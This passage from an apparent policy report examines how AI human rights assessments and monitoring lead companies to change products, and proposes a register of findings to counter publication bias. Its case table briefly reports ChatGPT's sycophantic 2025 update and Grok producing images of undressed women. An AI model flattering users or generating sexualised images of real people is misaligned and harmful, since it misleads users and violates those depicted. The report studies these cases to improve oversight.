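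The committee wants a single independent regulator with legal powers to monitor harms and punish wrongdoing. Its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), also calls for disclosure when AI systems could significantly affect people, and warns that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. The committee made 20 formal recommendations, including prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026).

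These conclusions rest on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings with academics, campaigners, companies, regulators and a minister. This is good evidence of gaps in the law, but it can't show how often those gaps affect people. The committee's case doesn't depend on one method of assessment. A regulator that could demand usage data and interview applicants could check one against the other.

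The government has not committed to any of this, and the deadline for its response has passed, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. A second parliamentary report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November. It is mainly about the most advanced AI models and lists independent verification of companies' safety claims and mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British law.

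The UN human rights office also recommends that states require a combination of human rights impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of AI systems in real use, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.

### When a finding changed a product

A finding helps people only if someone acts on it. The table lists some cases in which an organisation changed what it was doing after an assessment, and gives the main reason in each case to doubt that the assessment caused the change.

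| Case | Method | What changed | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's sycophantic update, 2025 | Monitoring of early use and user feedback | OpenAI began restoring the previous version within four days | Users were also complaining in public |
| Notes drafted by AI at UW Health | Monitoring of diagnosis codes | Staff redesigned a template and retrained clinicians | Little doubt about the cause, but the fault was in the records and may not have harmed patients |
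| Grok's images of undressed women, 2026 | Outsiders' counts over several days | X restricted the editing of pictures of real people nine days after the first published count | Victims, journalists and governments were pressing X too |
| Facebook in Myanmar, 2018 | Human rights impact assessment | Facebook hired reviewers who spoke local languages, and in 2021 it adopted a human rights policy | It had already hired 99 reviewers when it published the report |
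| Hiring tools in New York | Annual audits | Some employers stopped using the tools | They reacted to the legal duty and not to a finding |

Monitoring seems to have led to faster changes than HRIAs have. One likely reason is that monitoring results often go to the engineers who run the product and can restore an earlier version the same day. An HRIA often recommends slower work, such as hiring people who speak a language or adopting a policy. Speed is therefore a poor basis for comparing the two methods unless they have found similar problems.

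Continuous and periodic assessment can both fail to prompt action. X had the data to see the surge in Grok's images on the first day but took more than a week to restrict them. Meta listed scam advertisements as a risk in four annual reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, but the European Commission's preliminary view is that little changed.

The bigger difficulty is that these are the cases that became public. A company has a reason to announce a fault it has repaired and to keep quiet about one it has left alone, and thousands of small repairs are too dull for anyone to report. Suppose a company acts on a quarter of its findings, whichever method produced them, but an outside consultancy insists on publishing some of the interview findings that the company would have preferred to keep private. The public record could then make interviews look less likely to lead to repairs than other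 methods, even though the company acted on the same share of findings from each.

| | Interviews | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 40 | 400 |
| Findings that led to a change | 10 (25%) | 100 (25%) |
| Published findings | 20 | 23 |
| Published findings that led to a change | 8 (40%) | 20 (87%) |

Monitoring and interviews were equally likely to lead to action, but someone who read only the published findings would conclude that monitoring was more than twice as likely to do so, because the consultancy that used interviews was more honest about its failures. The real record could be biased in either direction. A scandal can expose a company's internal numbers, as the lawsuits against Meta did, while a human rights impact assessment that led to nothing may never be published.

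### What companies would have to disclose

Researchers would need a list of all the findings, including those that companies ignored, to find out which method leads to more action. Drug companies created a similar problem in medicine by publishing their successful trials and withholding the others. Researchers now register many trials before they begin, so that others can notice when results are missing. Companies could likewise announce each HRIA when they commission it and each indicator when they start to track it.

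For every finding, the company would record the date, the method, the severity, who received it, what they decided and why. It would later add whether it had changed the product and whether the harm had fallen. It could delay publishing details that might endanger someone or help an attacker, but it would still publish the entry itself. An independent auditor would need access to internal messages and engineering records to check that nobody had left out embarrassing findings. New York's experience suggests also requiring a central archive and a ban on overwriting old reports.

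One company would probably not produce enough findings for a fair comparison. If organisations acted on 40% of interview findings and 60% of monitoring findings of similar severity, detecting the difference would take about 94 findings from each method, according to the earlier formula for detecting a change. A company that interviewed people once a year might take a decade to collect that many, so a regulator would have to pool records from many companies.

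Even then, the methods might differ because companies use them for different problems. An experiment could help separate the effect of the method from the effect of the problem. When monitoring detected a harm, the company would choose at random whether to give its managers only the figures or also interviews with people affected. If managers acted more often or sooner after reading the interviews, the interviews would have added something the figures could not. The reverse experiment would be equally useful, with some managers receiving only an interviewer's account of a harm and others also learning how many people it affected.
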